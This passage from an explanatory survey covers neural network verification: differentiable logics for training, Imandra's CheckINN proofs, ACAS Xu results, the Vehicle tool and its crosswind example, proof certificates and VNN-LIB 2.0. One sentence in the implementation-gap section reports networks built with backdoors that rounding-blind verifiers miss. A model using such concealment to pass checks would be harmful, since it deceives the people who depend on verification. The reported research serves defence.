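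*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) says it is still unclear which of the many differentiable logics is best for training. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared several by running the cycle with the same formula for training and proof. The results below are for classification robustness on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.2, averaged over five training runs. "Undecided" means Marabou reached no answer within 30 seconds.

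| Training | Accuracy | Held under attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The network trained with fuzzy logic looks the safest under attack, but Marabou could not prove the property around any image. Marabou reached an answer in nearly every case, so almost all the balls around the images contain a counterexample that the attack missed. The attacks missed these partly because each one used the same logic as the training. In another experiment, a network trained with DL2 had to avoid confusing clothing with footwear. The property held for 99.8% of images under attacks that used DL2, but for only 61.8% under attacks that used QLL.

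QLL, short for Quantitative Linear Logic, is the researchers' own proposal. Its loss can fall below zero, so it still rewards a larger safety margin after the property holds. For the AND neuron, the two tightest requirements give the losses −b − 0.8 and b + 0.7, and QLL combines them with a smooth version of the maximum:

(1/p) log(e^(p(−b − 0.8)) + e^(p(b + 0.7)))

This is smallest at a bias of −0.75, in the middle of the acceptable range, whereas the DL2 penalty had no effect beyond −0.8. The margin can't be the whole explanation, because the loss in STL (a logic adapted from one for signals over time) can also fall below zero, and Marabou proved nothing for the networks trained with it. QLL's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 percentage points. The networks were also small, and Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative.

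They have no bound that links a low loss to a proved property. DL2's loss is provably zero if and only if the property holds, but Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. They prove a theorem for QLL that gives every value of the loss a logical meaning. So far the theorem covers only formulas without "for all", so it does not yet apply to robustness, which begins with "for all".

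## What did later tools, in Imandra and in Vehicle, do about the limits?

F* could prove properties of single neurons, but it worked poorly on larger networks and gave users little help when a proof failed. Komendantskaya's group tried to address these limits in two ways. The CheckINN library keeps the whole proof inside one language, but uses a language with stronger proof automation. Vehicle keeps a typed language for stating properties and uses a specialised solver for the proof about the network.

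### Proofs about every network of a kind

Desmartin and colleagues wrote CheckINN in Imandra, a functional programming language and interactive theorem prover originally designed for checking financial software. Every Imandra function is also valid code in the programming language OCaml, so a user can run a network on an input and prove theorems about it using the same definition. When Imandra refutes a claim, it returns a counterexample that the user can also run.

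CheckINN handles two kinds of property. A reachability property concerns one given network and holds if every input that satisfies one condition produces an output that satisfies another. Robustness is an example, and it was the only kind of property the F* library could prove. A structural property concerns every network of a certain kind, whatever its size. Proving one usually requires induction, showing that the property still holds each time a layer is added.

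The main example is a theorem about monotonicity. If all the weights, biases and inputs of a fully connected network are positive, then raising the inputs never lowers any output. Imandra could not prove this on the first attempt. It considered six forms of induction and settled on one that removes a layer at a time, but it got stuck on the remaining steps. The researchers looked at where it had stopped and supplied two lemmas:

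- If a layer's weights, biases and inputs are positive, then its outputs are positive.
- Under the same conditions, raising the layer's inputs never lowers its outputs.

Imandra proved both lemmas automatically and then finished proving the theorem. The second lemma covers the first layer. The first lemma guarantees that the next layer also receives positive inputs, so the same argument applies to it.

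Mathematically, positive weights are enough to make a neuron monotone, because the bias is the same before and after the inputs change, and activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease. The AND neuron has a negative bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it is still monotone. This makes its robustness very easy to prove. When both inputs are within ε of 1, the total is lowest at (1 − ε, 1 − ε), so checking that one point covers the whole square. However, ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so few networks in use are monotone.

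Desmartin and colleagues also looked for a structural property that would suit image networks. They used 144 drawings of happy and sad faces, each 9 by 9 pixels, and a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights over an image and records how well each patch matches. The last layer turns the resulting match strengths into scores for "happy" and "sad". We might hope that "happy" will score higher if its weights are larger than those for "sad" wherever the match is strong.

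That isn't true in general. Suppose the match strengths are 1 and 0.1, the weights for "happy" are 1 and 0, and the weights for "sad" are 0.9 and 10. "Happy" has the larger weight at the strong match, but its total is 1, while the total for "sad" is 1.9.

The researchers found two special cases in which the claim holds. In the first, every match strength is 0 or 1, so the weak matches contribute nothing. Imandra proved this case for lists of any length. In the second, every weight is 0 or 1 and enough of the matches are strong. This case has a short proof by hand, but Imandra could prove it only for lists of a fixed length, and the longest it could handle within 300 seconds was 8. To use either result, someone would have to build the network with these restrictions from the start.

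### Four definitions of robustness on one network

For robustness, Desmartin and colleagues used an Imandra method called Blast, which translates a claim into true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT solver (a solver for formulas without arithmetic). Blast can't handle real numbers, so they first converted the face network's weights to integers. They then tested it against four definitions. Two are classification robustness and standard robustness. The other two already appeared as training targets, and their exact forms are:

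Lipschitz robustness: for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

Approximate classification robustness: for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies N(x)_y ≥ η

Here N(x)_y is the score of the correct class y, and η is the score threshold. The researchers set ε, δ and η to 1 and L to 2, and tested one happy and one sad face.

| Definition | Happy face | Time | Sad face | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
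| Classification | Refuted | 96 s | Refuted | 89 s |
| Standard | Proved | 107 s | Proved | 108 s |
| Lipschitz | Proved | 111 s | Proved | 117 s |
| Approximate classification | Refuted | 90 s | Proved | 89 s |

So whether the same network counts as robust depends on the definition. For the sad face, the score for "sad" stays at 1 or more throughout the ball, but somewhere in it the score for "happy" is at least as high. This is the weakness of score thresholds that showed up in training.

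The choice of distance explains another disagreement. The definition of standard robustness printed in the paper uses the L0 norm, which counts how many numbers differ. With a δ of 1, one of the two scores may therefore change by any amount, which can flip the class.

The Lipschitz results add nothing to the standard ones. The inputs are whole numbers, so every other image in the ball is at a distance of exactly 1. At that distance the Lipschitz condition allows the output to change by up to 2, while standard robustness already limits the change to 1.

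The running times are also less impressive than they look. Desmartin and colleagues suggest restricting the pixels to 0 and 1. With that restriction and the L0 norm, the ball contains only 82 images: the original and one for each of the 81 pixels that could flip. Running the network on all 82 would settle the question.

### The aircraft benchmark

A harder test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five measurements as input, such as the distance to an intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The first of the benchmark's ten safety properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Blast never finished on these networks, even with integer weights.

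Desmartin and colleagues made more progress with Imandra's general proof automation after two changes. The first replaced the slow lists of lists with a function that takes a row and a column and returns the matrix entry directly.

This also changed how CheckINN treats matrix sizes. Imandra has no refinement types, so the list version checks sizes while the program runs and returns an error if they don't match. The new version returns 0 for any position outside the matrix. That simplifies the proofs, but a matrix of the wrong size no longer causes an error.

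Second, the researchers stopped Imandra from splitting every ReLU into its two pieces and gave it two rules instead: ReLU returns x if x is at least 0, and 0 if x is at most 0. Imandra applies a rule only where the sign of x is already known. With these changes, it proved property 1 for an integer-weight network in just under a minute and a half.

But these were not the original networks. The researchers had pruned them to 10% of their size by removing the smallest weights. Their results compare the pruned networks with results for the full ones from Reluplex, the forerunner of Marabou. They label the outcomes "SAT" and "UNSAT", which for Reluplex mean a counterexample and a proof. If the labels mean the same for Imandra, the results for two of the properties, with real-valued weights, are:

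| | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, full networks | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Property 1, pruned networks | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Property 4, full networks | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Property 4, pruned networks | 0 | 36 | 5 |

On this reading, pruning made the networks small enough for Imandra but destroyed properties that the full networks had. Converting weights to integers can also destroy a property. For property 10, which was tested on a single network, Imandra proved the pruned network safe but found a counterexample once the weights were integers as well. Continuous verification allows such changes to a network, and these results show why the proof has to come after the change. Imandra was orders of magnitude faster in the speed comparison, but it is hard to learn much from this because Imandra was solving smaller and often different problems.

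Desmartin and colleagues acknowledge that Imandra did not scale to the full networks or match specialised solvers. They suggest connecting it to one, such as Marabou.

### One specification for three tools

Vehicle is built around such a connection. *Vehicle*, a 2025 invited talk by Daggitt, Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, puts the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover at a few hundred neurons. Specialised solvers can handle up to millions, but they can't reason about the program around the network, which interactive provers do well. A proof about the whole system therefore needs a third version of the property, in addition to the two already needed for training and verification.

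Vehicle compiles a single typed specification into a loss function for training, queries for Marabou, and code for the interactive theorem prover Agda.

Types play a smaller part in Vehicle than in StarChild, where type checking was the proof. Vehicle's types catch mistakes such as mismatched sizes and help the compiler work out whether a property suits a given tool. Marabou, for instance, accepts only linear conditions, so if a user multiplies two unknowns somewhere in a 300-line specification, Vehicle can use its type checker to explain where the problem comes from.

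### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The controller is a neural network that takes the current measurement s′ and the previous one s, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. They aim to prove that the car never leaves the road.

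The Agda proof needs one fact about the network. Whenever both measurements are within 3.25 of the centre, the output must satisfy:

−1.25 < c + 2s′ − s < 1.25

To see where these numbers come from, suppose the car was at p and is now at p′. If nothing changed, it would move by the same amount again, to 2p′ − p. The controller adds c, and the wind adds at most 1. Using measurements in place of true positions adds an error of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next measurement is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to the next step. Agda can carry out this induction without information about the network's internals.

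The network doesn't work in metres, though. The program first rescales each measurement from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so s′ = 8x₀ − 4 and s = 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's actual inputs. The limit of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Marabou has to look for violations, and one way to violate the property is c + 2s′ − s ≤ −1.25. If we substitute the new variables and write y₀ for the output, this becomes:

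16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

Vehicle generates this query and a second one for the other side of the inequality. A reader couldn't tell from the query that the property is about a road. People understand the property in metres, but solvers need it in rescaled numbers, and neither kind of prover is suited to linking the two. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Vehicle translates in both directions, so if Marabou finds a counterexample with x₀ = 0.75, Vehicle reports a measurement of 2 metres.

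The example shows how the proofs fit together, but it isn't a difficult control problem. The formula c = s − 2s′ makes the middle expression exactly 0, so this car doesn't need a neural network. Daggitt and colleagues call it a toy scenario. They also say Vehicle is hard to apply to images and language, where often nobody can write down what a correct answer is.

Agda has no access to the network's weights. It treats the network as an unknown function and calls Vehicle to check whether Marabou has verified the property. Agda users recheck their work several times a minute, and running Marabou each time would take too long, so Vehicle stores the result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. Each time someone retrains the network in the cycle of training and proof, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has verified the new version.

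### Checking the solver's answer

With this design, a user has to trust a lot of software. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the loss function and the Marabou queries match the specification, but they have not proved the same for the translation to Agda. Agda also accepts Marabou's result without checking it. A user can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it is hard to check a result that no counterexample exists.

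For such cases, Marabou can produce a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. For the AND neuron with an ε of 0.1, a counterexample would need x₁ ≥ 0.9, x₂ ≥ 0.9 and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ < 0.9. If we multiply each of the first two conditions by 0.5 and add them, we get 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.9, which contradicts the third. The certificate only has to list the multipliers, which can be checked with a few multiplications and additions even if a solver may take a long time to find them.

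A network with many ReLUs may need a separate list for each of many combinations of pieces. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues say in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that such proofs are often extremely large, which limits their use.

The checker can also have errors. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic. It was much slower, taking about 106 seconds in tests on 90 queries, compared with about 0.05 seconds for Marabou's checker. They later completed a full proof that the new checker was correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Verifying the checker suits Imandra better than verifying the aircraft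 networks did, because the checker is an ordinary program that people wrote and understand, so they can prove it correct once and use it for many networks. Vehicle's developers also want Agda to check certificates, but they list this as future work.

### The network that actually runs

Cordeiro and colleagues name five things that a complete verification tool would need: specifications with a precise meaning, a way to bridge the embedding gap, certificates, support for training, and a guarantee that covers the program people run. In 2025, no tool had all five. They credit Vehicle with all except certificates and the guarantee.

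They call the last of these the implementation gap. Verifiers usually work on a copy of the network in the standard ONNX file format and treat its weights as real numbers. The deployed network uses rounded numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. An ONNX file doesn't fix the order of every addition, and a graphics processor may change the order to run faster.

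Ignoring rounding can have serious consequences. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Zombori and co-authors, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Such a verifier can also find a counterexample that doesn't exist in the rounded network. Software verifiers could in principle check the low-level code directly, but its size and complexity make this difficult. Integer weights avoid some of these problems but need different solvers.

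Another problem was VNN-LIB, the language in which tools send queries to solvers. Its first version had no formal definition, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It also had no compact way to write properties. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, have since given the language a formal grammar, a type system and a precise meaning, and checked the definitions in Agda. Matthew Daggitt, a co-author, also worked on CheckINN and Vehicle. A query can now refer to the same network twice. Properties such as monotonicity require this because they compare the network's outputs on two different inputs.

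The new version also requires users to declare the type of numbers a network uses. If they declare 32-bit numbers, the query concerns arithmetic rounded to that precision. If they declare "real", they explicitly allow the solver to ignore rounding and accept that its answer may be wrong for the deployed network. Roy and colleagues included this option because many existing solvers work only with real numbers.

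VNN-LIB 2.0 can't give the network file a precise meaning, because the file's format, ONNX, still doesn't have one. Roy and colleagues specify what any network format must define, and leave those definitions to be filled in for each version of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX formally, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.
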